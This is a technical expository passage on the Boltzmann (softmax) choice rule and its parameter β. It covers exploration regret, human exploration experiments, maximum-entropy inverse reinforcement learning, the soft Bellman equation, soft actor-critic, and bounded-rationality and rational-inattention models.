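For a single arm, their measure of information is log(1 + s(a)²/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. With σ = 0.5, this bonus raises the probability of choosing the less certain arm in the same example from 27% to only 30%. β doesn't multiply the bonus here, so information counts for less relative to reward as β grows. In practice they give the bonus its own weight, which they adjust during training. On simulated robots, their algorithms outperformed versions that relied on random actions alone. They also prove that average regret on bandits goes to zero, though for a variant in which the learner sometimes takes the most informative action.

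### Boltzmann Q-learning

Q-learning replaces an arm's average reward with Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. After every step, the learner moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the situation it has reached. Boltzmann Q-learning, which puts these estimates in the exponent, was in use for more than three decades before anyone bounded its regret when rewards continue indefinitely. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) did so in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* for schedules β = b log n, where n is the number of steps so far.

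Their bound on the regret after N steps is the sum of two terms, which grow like

N^(0.5 + 4a) and N^(1 − b × gap/2)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here a is b times the largest possible total future reward, and the gap is the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one. The first term covers errors in the estimates and gets worse as b rises, because the learner explores less. The second covers deliberate choices of worse actions, and improves. If the gap is as large as the rewards allow, the best compromise gives growth of about N^0.94. With a gap a tenth of that size it is N^0.994, which is almost no guarantee at all.

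The same authors analyse a learner that picks a completely random action with a slowly decreasing probability and otherwise follows a Boltzmann policy whose β rises as a small power of n. They prove that its regret grows at most slightly faster than N^0.9, whatever the gap. They call this learner effectively ε-greedy, meaning that it takes the best-looking action except for an occasional random one, but that is only accurate if β rises quickly. Their bound requires β to grow more slowly than n^0.05, which is only about 2 after a million steps. Algorithms that add a bonus for uncertainty achieve √N regret. These are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that Boltzmann Q-learning does worse than those algorithms, but nobody has shown that it does as well. Singh and colleagues leave open whether plain Q-learning can reach N^(2/3), the rate for ε-greedy exploration on bandits.

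### Random and directed exploration in people

A Boltzmann learner explores at random, without favoring the options it knows least about. Psychologists call this random exploration, and call a preference for uncertain options directed exploration. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, looked for both in 14 people who, while in a brain scanner, chose repeatedly among four slot machines. Each machine's average payoff drifted unpredictably, so old information went out of date and exploring stayed worthwhile. Eleven of the 14 said afterwards that they had sometimes tried different machines to find out which was currently best.

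The researchers fitted three rules to the choices: ε-greedy, Boltzmann, and Boltzmann with a bonus for uncertainty. The Boltzmann rule fitted much better than ε-greedy, and the best-fitting bonus was negligible. The small bonus may be partly due to the task. If people believe that the machines change quickly, every machine they haven't tried in the last few rounds seems about equally uncertain, and a bonus would make little difference to their choices.

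Daw and colleagues classed a choice as exploratory if the fitted model rated another machine more highly. By that definition, 1,515 of 4,161 choices (36%) were exploratory, and part of the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active during them. But a choice can also meet this definition because someone pressed the wrong button. Exploration and carelessness both make choices less predictable, so a fitted value of β doesn't distinguish between them.

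In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task, which can separate them. Like the example of the diner with one meal left, it relies on the fact that a person making a final choice has no reason to explore. In each game, the player chooses between two slot machines whose payoffs vary around fixed means with a standard deviation of 8 points, as *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then has either one free choice or six.

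In some games, the first four choices show one machine once and the other three times. Directed exploration is the increase in how often people pick the less familiar machine when they have six choices left instead of one. In other games, they see each machine twice, and random exploration is the corresponding increase in how often they pick the machine with the lower average so far. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing against the one-choice games controls for how variable people's choices are anyway and how much they like or dislike the unknown. Wilson and colleagues found that both kinds of exploration increased with the number of choices left. People therefore seem to lower their β when randomness could be useful, which they wouldn't do if β only measured how error-prone they were.

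Another method varies uncertainty instead of the number of choices. Under a Boltzmann policy with two options, the log-odds of choosing the first, plotted against the difference in estimated reward, form a straight line with slope β. A bonus for uncertainty shifts the line sideways, while extra randomness makes it flatter. Samuel Gershman used this distinction in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018) and found evidence for both kinds of exploration in two experiments. A model combining both kinds fitted the choices best.

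Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, report a similar mixture in two studies with 985 participants. They separate three influences on choice: the options' relative uncertainty, their total uncertainty, and the difference in their estimated rewards. A Boltzmann policy with a fixed β includes only the last. People prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety showed less directed exploration. Such links to personality may not be general, however. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) compared three bandit tasks and found no connection between exploration and personality or psychiatric measures.

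Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of exploration depend on different processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (2017), magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex reduced directed exploration in the Horizon Task and left random exploration unchanged. Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025), in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, applied weak electrical currents to the frontopolar cortex and saw no effect on an exploration task. The techniques differ too much for this to count as a failed replication, but the causal claim needs more support than one positive result. In the study of temporal discounting, people's preference for sooner rewards over later ones was related to their directed exploration but not to their random exploration, which also suggests different processes.

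It is also unclear how much seemingly random exploration is truly random. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) tries to divide the apparent noise in people's choices into a random part and a part determined by what they have seen. For example, if a player always switches machines after two poor payoffs in a row, a model that tracks only average payoffs would treat those switches as noise and fit a β that is too low.

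## Entropy in the objective since 2008: choices that unfold over many steps

A Boltzmann learner explores because it doesn't yet know the rewards. Starting in 2008, researchers also added entropy to the objective for problems with many steps, first to predict people's routes and later to train agents. Both uses required a way to measure the randomness of a whole sequence of choices, and the obvious measure is wrong when chance affects the outcome.

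The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, such as the junctions in a city, and in each state s the agent picks an action a. The action earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ. A policy now gives a probability for every action in every state. A path is one complete sequence of states and actions.

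### Predicting taxi drivers' routes

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would explain observed behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used this approach to model how taxi drivers choose routes. They described each route by its features f, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum θ·f with unknown weights θ.

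Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that it is enough to match the drivers' average features. If the model's routes average as many interstate miles and left turns as the drivers' routes, both sets of routes have the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many different mixtures of routes have the same averages. The weights are ambiguous too, since every route is optimal when all the weights are zero.

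Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with Jaynes's rule. Among the distributions over whole paths that match the average features, they took the one with the highest entropy. The derivation is the same as for a single choice with a known mean, except that there is one multiplier for each feature:

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

The multipliers are the reward weights times β, much as the multipliers on win totals give the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. A computer finds them by comparing the drivers' average for each feature with the average the model predicts. If the drivers average three left turns per trip and the model predicts four, the computer lowers the weight on left turns, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match for every feature.

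The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. The researchers divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too roundabout or too noisy. They fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination of each trip.

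| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the observed routes better than all the alternatives by a clear margin, which is difficult when drivers are inconsistent. The maximum-entropy model did significantly better than the others, but its lead over Boltzmann choice at each junction was small. The difference was larger in the average log-probability of the drivers' actual routes, which was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the junction model. A typical route was therefore about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model.

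The two models give different probabilities even when all routes are equally good. Suppose a driver can take a direct road or a second road that later splits in two, and all three routes have the same reward. The junction model gives the direct road a probability of 1/2 and the other two routes 1/4 each. The path model gives each route 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues count this in favour of the path model, because the probability of a route shouldn't depend on where the forks are.

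### When outcomes are random

On a road map, a given left turn always leads to the same street. In other problems, the next state depends partly on chance. For these, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of the path's chance events. They described this as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The approximation can be poor. Suppose someone chooses between a sure reward of 1.5 and a coin flip that pays either 0 or 3. The average is 1.5 either way. At β = 1, the sure reward has a weight of exp(1.5) = 4.48. The gamble has two paths, with a total weight of

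0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(3) = 10.54

so the model predicts that the person will gamble 70% of the time. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that one very good outcome can dominate such a calculation even when terrible outcomes are likely. An agent that follows this rule takes extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

The error comes from maximising entropy over paths as if the person controlled the coin as well as the choice. In the resulting distribution, 95% of the gambles pay 3, although the coin is fair. If we fitted this model to someone who picks each option half the time, we would also wrongly infer that they dislike the gamble for some reason other than the money.

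Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing the entropy. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action given only what the person has seen so far:

H = Σ H(aₜ | states up to t, actions before t)

The probabilities of chance events stay fixed, and only the policy varies. The gamble and the sure reward then have the same expected value, and no further choices follow either one, so the policy chooses each with a probability of 50%.

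This also restores the guarantee from the forecasting game. A forecaster who knows the average features and predicts each action from what has happened so far gets the lowest worst-case expected log loss by using the causal-entropy policy. The path-weighted model lacks that guarantee when outcomes are random. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), extends the approach to games between several agents.

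### The soft Bellman equation

If a designer wants an agent to maximise the expected total of reward plus H/β over all steps, the solution follows by working backwards from the last step, where the agent faces a single choice. The Boltzmann policy is optimal for that choice and achieves a score of (1/β) log Σ exp(β r), which is the soft value of the state, V(s).

One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and leads to a state whose soft value is already known. Its total worth is therefore

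Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The agent again faces a single choice, with Q in place of reward, so

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

and the same step can be repeated back to the start. The equations for Q and V together are the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, from the 1950s, has the highest Q in place of the log-sum-exp. Chance events enter through a plain average and choices through a log-sum-exp, which is why the coin flip no longer looks attractive. If the problem never ends, a computer can start from any guess for V and apply the equations repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so for γ below 1 there is exactly one solution.

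As Pitis notes, econometricians had this equation decades before reinforcement learning researchers did. John Rust derived it in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, by adding Gumbel noise to the value of each action.

The equation has a side effect. A state that offers ten outcomes worth 0 has a soft value of (log 10)/β, because the agent gets credit for choosing randomly among them. Suppose the alternative is a state with a single outcome worth 1. The agent picks the ten worthless outcomes with probability

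10 / (10 + exp(β))

which is 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.33 at β = 3. The preference reverses at β = log 10, or about 2.3. This isn't an error in solving the problem, since variety is part of the objective, but a designer who cares mainly about reward may not have intended it.

The path model for taxi routes has the same property. When nothing is random, weighting whole paths and solving the soft Bellman equation give the same policy. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) illustrates this with a small tree. The first branch leads to two outcomes worth 1, the second to one outcome worth 1, and the third to one worth 0. At β = 1, the path model gives the branches probabilities of 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. A chooser who looked only at the best reward on each branch would give them 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Even as β → ∞, the path model takes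 the first branch twice as often as the second.

Two routes of equal quality may well attract twice as much traffic as one. But if the ten outcomes are just ten ways of doing the same useless thing, this effect is the red bus/blue bus problem spread over several steps. A designer can remove it by replacing the sum in V with an average, which is equivalent to using a base measure that divides one unit of weight equally among the actions in each state. Ten outcomes worth 0 then have a combined value of 0, but adding a poor option lowers the value of a state.

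### Soft actor-critic

The soft Bellman equation is easy to solve for a few thousand states, but a robot has infinitely many joint positions and motor commands. Soft actor-critic (Haarnoja et al., 2018) approximates the solution with neural networks. The critic network estimates Q from stored experience, and the actor network outputs a simple distribution over actions, usually a bell curve. Training reduces the KL divergence between the actor's distribution and the Boltzmann policy for the critic's estimates.

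With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral, and the problem of how to count options becomes one of which coordinates to use. A steering command could be expressed as an angle or as the curvature of the resulting path, and a uniform distribution over angles is not uniform over curvatures. Pitis points out that soft actor-critic measures entropy in whatever coordinates the designer chose for the actions, so these coordinates act as an unstated base measure.

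The first version of the algorithm needed a separately tuned reward scale for each task. In a later version from the same year, the designer sets a target entropy instead. The algorithm raises the temperature when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random. It fixes the entropy and maximises reward, with the temperature as the multiplier, whereas Jaynes fixed the mean reward and maximised entropy. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a target entropy of 0.83 gives a temperature of 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the temperature to 10 and leaves the policy unchanged. The designer still has to choose the target, and a single temperature applies in every state, including states where only one precise action works.

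Soft actor-critic did better than most other methods on the standard simulated robots, but it has not become the usual choice for real ones. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) report in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that most recent work on robot control combines imitation of examples with fine-tuning by methods that don't maximise entropy. The main one is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves expected reward in small, restricted steps. They list the computation required, sensitivity to settings and ease of customisation as the usual reasons for preferring PPO.

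### Why an agent might want entropy

As with a single choice, an agent that sees the full state and aims only to maximise expected reward never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Justifying entropy in the objective therefore requires changing the problem.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, find the usual reasons for adding entropy to the objective weak. Entropy can improve exploration, but an agent can explore randomly without an entropy term, and researchers often switch the randomness off when they measure final performance. The link with probabilistic inference, in its direct form, leads to the risk-seeking behaviour of the coin-flip example. Some researchers also argue that entropy makes the optimisation smoother, but that doesn't explain why solving a different problem should give a good answer to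 the original one.

They propose two problems that entropy does solve. The first is a search for a hidden goal. Suppose a patient has illness A with probability 0.8 or illness B with probability 0.2, each illness has its own drug, and the doctor prescribes by the same random rule at every visit until the patient recovers. If the rule picks the right drug with probability π, recovery takes 1/π visits on average, so the doctor should minimise

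0.8/π(A) + 0.2/π(B)

The best probabilities for prescribing the two drugs are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 and an average of 1.8 visits. Always prescribing the drug for A would never cure a patient with B. The best probabilities form a Boltzmann policy at β = 1 if the reward for each drug is half the logarithm of the probability of the illness it treats.

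The mathematics is right, but the result depends on the doctor not remembering earlier visits. A doctor who prescribes the drug for A and switches to the other drug if it fails needs only 1.2 visits on average and doesn't have to choose at random. So the argument applies to agents that must repeat one fixed rule. Even then, the reward has to be this particular logarithm. A designer who set the reward to 1 for a cure wouldn't get the optimal policy.

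### Insurance against changed rewards

The other problem is a game against an adversary who changes the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, at β = 1, expected reward plus entropy equals the worst-case expected reward when the adversary can pick any probabilities q and replace r(a) with r(a) − log q(a). If two options are worth 2 and 1, the Boltzmann policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and its expected reward plus entropy is 2.31. The adversary's best reply makes both options worth 2.31, so favouring either one would gain nothing.

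This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because −log q is never negative, so in a single choice all of the adversary's rewards are at least as high as the originals. Subtracting log 2 from all of them gives a more useful comparison, because the adversary's set then includes the original rewards.

| Policy | Reward if nothing changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better option | 2.00 | 1.31 |
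| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 1.73 | 1.62 |

The Boltzmann policy lowers reward by 0.27 if the rewards are right and raises it by 0.31 in the worst case. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the designer fears the reward changes that the worst case covers. That set of changes comes from the formula for Shannon's entropy rather than from any particular task. Eysenbach and Levine note that other entropies protect against other sets of rewards, so robustness alone doesn't single out the Boltzmann policy.

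*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the argument to changes in how the world responds to actions. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learns to push a puck to a goal and is then tested with an obstacle that wasn't there in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a single route, which almost always hits the obstacle. The policy trained with entropy in the objective uses many routes and often gets the puck around it.

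Eysenbach and Levine's theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case score over a set of changed environments, and the set grows with the policy's entropy. A target entropy in soft actor-critic therefore also sets a minimum size for the set. But the bound applies to a different reward from the one used in training. To be robust for a reward r, which must be positive, the agent has to train on a pessimistic version that includes log r and the entropy of the next state. Computing this version generally requires a model of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine also find that only fairly large entropy bonuses give robustness, and they don't claim their method is the best available.

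### Pitis's axioms

Pitis argues for entropy from principles of rational choice. The obvious obstacle is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory, whose independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes. Three songs with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have a mean reward of 1.58 under the Boltzmann policy with β = 1, but the soft Bellman equation values the same choice at 2.41.

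The proposed solution separates chance from choice. If a radio station picks the song, the outcome is imposed on the listener and independence applies, so the value is 1.58. If the listener picks, even with the same probabilities, they can still do something else, and Pitis treats the extra 0.83 as the value of that ability. Independence then applies to random events in the environment but not to the agent's own randomising.

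Four requirements cover the agent's choices:

- The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their Q-values. This is Luce's condition plus the assumption about differences, and Pitis calls it Policy IIA.
- An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Pitis calls this Value IIA.
- A better action always has a higher probability than a worse one.
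- Improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

Pitis proves that, with at least three actions and discount factors below 1, an agent that also obeys expected-utility theory for chance events meets all four requirements if and only if it follows the soft Bellman equation for some β > 0. The theorem yields the Boltzmann policy, the entropy bonus and the equation for V together.

Policy IIA gives the exponential by the argument already used for Luce's axiom. Value IIA gives the entropy bonus. Let f(p) be the value of adding an action that the agent then chooses with probability p. Starting with one action, the agent can gain a second and then a third, or the same two in the opposite order, and the total value must be the same:

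f(π₂/(1 − π₃)) + f(π₃) = f(π₃/(1 − π₂)) + f(π₂)

The function f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p) satisfies this, because both sides become −(1/β) log(1 − π₂ − π₃). Pitis shows that it is the only function that satisfies both this and the remaining requirements. In the three-song example, removing the best song lowers the value from 2.41 to 1.31, a loss of 1.09, and 1 − exp(−1.09) is the song's probability of 0.665.

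Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption. Without it, an agent could choose by the Boltzmann formula and still value each state by its best action alone, with no entropy bonus. The axiom also implies the side effect with ten worthless outcomes. An agent at β = 1 picks each outcome with probability 0.1, so removing one must lower the value of the set by −log 0.9, or about 0.105, even though nine identical outcomes remain. Anyone who finds that loss unreasonable has a reason to reject the axiom.

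The third requirement is the one that excludes an agent that always takes the best action. Such an agent gives zero probability to both a poor action and a terrible one, whereas the requirement is that the poor one be more likely. It isn't obvious why an agent with no reason to take either should have to distinguish between them.

Pitis accepts that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable, and calls choosing between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations a design decision. In McFadden's model the extra 0.83 was real enjoyment, because the listener played each song on the days when it appealed most. An agent that already knows all its rewards has no such hidden information to use.

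### The price in reward

Pitis's result that expected reward, without the entropy bonus, never falls as β rises has a short proof. Take two temperatures, τ₁ < τ₂, with optimal policies that earn total rewards J₁ and J₂ and have total entropies H₁ and H₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature:

J₁ + τ₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + τ₁H₂

J₂ + τ₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + τ₂H₁

Adding the two lines gives (τ₂ − τ₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the policy for the higher temperature has at least as much entropy as the policy for the lower one. The first line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ τ₁(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the reward of the higher-temperature policy is no greater than that of the other.

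The loss in total discounted reward compared with the best deterministic policy is at most (log n)/(β(1 − γ)), where n is the number of actions. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is 23 at β = 10 and 2.3 at β = 100, compared with a highest possible total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A designer who cares only about reward and can solve the problem exactly should therefore make β as large as possible.

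### When the entropy term misleads

Zhang and colleagues show how much harm the side effect can do when an agent needs precision. In their simplest example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where the agent earns 1 if its next action is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where every action earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and then act precisely.

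At a temperature of 1, the objective favours the bad state because the range of acceptable actions there is ten times as wide. This adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 in entropy, more than the difference of 2 in reward. The exact solution goes to the bad state about 58% of the time, and the preference reverses only when β is above about 1.2. When Zhang and colleagues ran soft actor-critic, its bell-curve distribution over actions settled in the middle of the wrong half. PPO learned the correct first action.

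They generalise this into a theorem: in any Markov decision process with continuous actions, extra states can be inserted that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the entropy-maximising policy follow any chosen distribution, even that of the worst possible policy. More training doesn't help, because the bad policy is the correct solution to the objective with entropy. The theorem proves that such processes exist, but not that they are common. It is consistent with Pitis's bound, which depends on a finite number of actions and shrinks as β grows, because here whoever designs the extra states can adjust the rewards and ranges to the temperature.

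The experiments give some idea of where traps arise in practice. In simulation, soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with a realistic one. In the vehicle task, the agent undervalued the one narrow range of actions that would have brought it back to the path, because the states further off the path offered more entropy.

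It did better than PPO on three other tasks: balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. The entropy term got the hopping robot out of a mediocre solution by leading it to lean forward, which looked like a poor move by the reward estimates at that stage of training but made higher rewards possible later.

Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so the comparison alone can't show that entropy caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a version of soft actor-critic that estimates values both with and without the entropy term, and ignores the term wherever the two estimates disagree strongly. This version corrected most of the errors in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. They don't recommend it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two estimates across all possible actions becomes unrealistic in high dimensions.

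## Bounded rationality, 2011 to 2020: the parameter as a measure of how well someone chooses

Pitis's axioms require an agent to choose at random but don't explain why it would want to. Research on bounded rationality attributes imperfect choice to the effort of finding the best option. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have limited time and attention, so they look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. From about 2011, several papers measured this effort in units of information, and β became a measure of how much effort a chooser can put in.

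### Paying to depart from habit

Suppose that someone who gave a choice no thought would follow a policy π0, called the reference policy. It could be a habit, or a uniform choice if all the options look alike. Thinking changes π0 into a new policy π. Ortega and Braun, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, charge for this change in proportion to the KL divergence, so the chooser maximises

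E[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0)

The factor 1/β is the price of information in units of reward. Many authors write it as a separate weight λ, the KL coefficient.

The method that found the best policy for the music app also works here. Define

q(a) = π0(a) exp(β r(a)) / Z

where Z = Σ π0(b) exp(β r(b)). The logarithm of q/π0 is β r − log Z, so for any policy π,

E[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖q)

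The last term is zero only when π = q, so the best policy is proportional to π0 exp(βr). If π0 is uniform over n options, KL(π‖π0) equals log n − H, and the result is the ordinary Boltzmann policy.

This is the earlier formula with a base measure, but π0 now describes how the chooser behaves before thinking. For example, a diner might habitually order dishes worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

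| β | Dish worth 0 | Dish worth 1 | Dish worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

At β = 0 the diner follows the habit instead of ordering at random. At β = 1 the diner still orders the middle dish more often than the best one, and the mean reward is 1.06. An observer who wrongly assumed a uniform π0 would estimate from this mean that β is about 0.1 instead of 1, so a strong bad habit can look like almost no rationality. The diner never orders a dish that has zero probability under the habit, whatever the value of β.

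*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* develops the same model and distinguishes two ways to derive the formula. In the first, an observer estimating someone's behaviour maximises entropy for a given mean reward; in the second, the person acting maximises mean reward for a given amount of information. The second derivation gives that person a reason to behave randomly, which Jaynes's argument didn't, provided that KL divergence measures the effort of thinking.

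### Why the cost is a logarithm

The same paper derives the cost from three assumptions. Narrowing a choice down from a set of options to a smaller set costs an amount that depends only on p, the probability that the reference policy would have landed in the smaller set anyway. Narrowing down in two steps costs the same in total as doing it in one. And a less probable result costs more. If f(p) is the cost, the second assumption means that

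f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

and the only functions that satisfy all three are f(p) = −(1/β) log p with β positive. For example, someone who picks one of eight equally likely dishes by ruling out half of them three times pays 3(log 2)/β, which equals the (log 8)/β of picking it directly.

The paper supports this with an analogy to physics. Compressing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p. But setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes one bit of information in each case, and the work required differs. The analogy therefore suggests a logarithm but doesn't determine what β should be for a person.

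The second assumption is the most open to doubt, because people often save effort by splitting a decision into steps. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) studies a much wider class of effort measures and finds that splitting a decision can reduce the total effort under many of them. Under the KL divergence, it makes no difference. The paper suggests interpreting the KL divergence as the part of the effort that no strategy can avoid, which would make it more a lower limit on effort than a measure of the effort people actually make.

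### Drawing options until one will do

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a procedure that produces these choice probabilities. The chooser draws an option from π0 and accepts it with probability

exp(β (r − r\*))

where r\* is the highest reward available. After a rejection, the chooser draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting an option on any one try is proportional to π0 exp(βr), so the accepted option follows exactly that policy. With a uniform π0, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.834, the chooser accepts the worst option 19% of the time, the middle one 43% of the time and the best one always. A higher β makes the chooser pickier, and Ortega and colleagues call it the "degree of rationality".

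This avoids comparing every option. Their simulation has a million options, whose rewards are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 10, the chooser inspects about 19 options on average and gets a mean reward of 0.89. The average number inspected would be about the same with two million options and the same spread of rewards.

The chooser doesn't need to work out the best trade-off between reward and effort. Doing so would itself take effort, and deciding how much effort to spend on it would take more. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) instead describes an agent that searches for the best option until it runs out of resources. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have been maximising reward minus information cost. That isn't true of every interrupted search, however. Suppose someone draws twice at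 random, with replacement, from options worth 0, 1 and 2, and keeps the better draw. The probabilities of ending up with 0, 1 and 2 are 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9. A Boltzmann policy with a uniform π0 would multiply the probability by the same factor for each extra unit of reward, but here the factors are 3 and about 1.67.

### When the reference policy adapts

An agent that faces many situations could economise by doing the same thing in most of them. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, imagine a robot with little memory and look for the simplest policy that achieves a given return. They measure simplicity by how little information the robot's actions carry about its situation. A robot that always turns left needs none. The solution is

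π(a|s) ∝ π0(a) exp(β Q(s, a))

where π0(a) is now the robot's own average frequency of taking action a across situations. The policy and its average have to be consistent with each other, so a computer solves for both together. An action that the robot rarely takes gets a small π0, which discourages the robot from using more actions than it needs.

Still and Precup present this as an optimal form of Boltzmann exploration, but β here trades return against simplicity, and the objective does not reward learning. They acknowledge that this part of the theory lacks "any notion of curiosity", and then add a second term that favours actions whose results differ most from what usually happens next. With that term, the robot explores even at a temperature of zero.

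### Rational inattention

In economics, the corresponding theory is rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 1998. In this theory, a person doesn't know the rewards but can give up some reward to learn about them. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015), the person can investigate anything, in any detail, but loses an amount of reward λ for each unit by which the investigation is expected to reduce the entropy of their beliefs. λ is roughly the reward lost per yes-or-no question, if the person asks efficient ones. After investigating, the person always takes the option with the highest expected reward.

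Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy leads to

P(a | rewards) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ π0(b) exp(r(b)/λ)

so β is 1/λ. The term π0(a) is the probability of ending up with option a, averaged over all the rewards that the person thought possible. The person in effect chooses π0 too, by maximising the average of λ log Σ π0(b) exp(r(b)/λ) over those possibilities. A habit in Ortega and Braun's model can be a bad one, but here π0 is the best one available given the person's beliefs and the price of information.

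Their running example is a commuter who knows the train but not the buses. Suppose the train is worth 0.6 and a bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, which are equally likely. Solving for the commuter's best strategy gives:

| β | Takes the bus if it is slow | Takes the bus if it is fast | Average, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
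| 10 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

When β is below about 0.82, checking the bus isn't worth the effort, so the commuter always takes the train. An ordinary Boltzmann policy at β = 1 would take the slow bus 35% of the time and the fast one 60%. A low β therefore makes this commuter rely on what they already believe, and their behaviour isn't erratic.

The policy reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann policy when the options look identical beforehand, whatever else the person believes, because π0 is then uniform. The ordinary policy suits someone choosing among unfamiliar brands better than a regular ordering at a café.

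The adaptive π0 also solves the red bus/blue bus problem. If the commuter knows that two buses are always equally fast, adding the second doesn't change the combined probability of taking a bus. A new option can also make an old one more likely to be chosen, which can't happen in any random utility model. Suppose the commuter with β = 0.8 gets a third option, worth 5 when the bus is slow and −5 when it is fast. The commuter now has good reason to find out whether the bus is fast, and after doing so takes it on about half of all days instead of never.

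This theory gives β a precise meaning, but the meaning depends on what limits the person. If each unit of information reduces people's payoff by a fixed amount, doubling all the rewards makes them investigate more and choose better, as a constant β predicts. If people can process only a fixed amount of information, as in some of Sims's work, doubling the rewards leaves their choices unchanged, so β on the new scale is half what it was. In this second case, Matějka and McKay's formula still applies within each problem, but a β from one problem can't be used in another.

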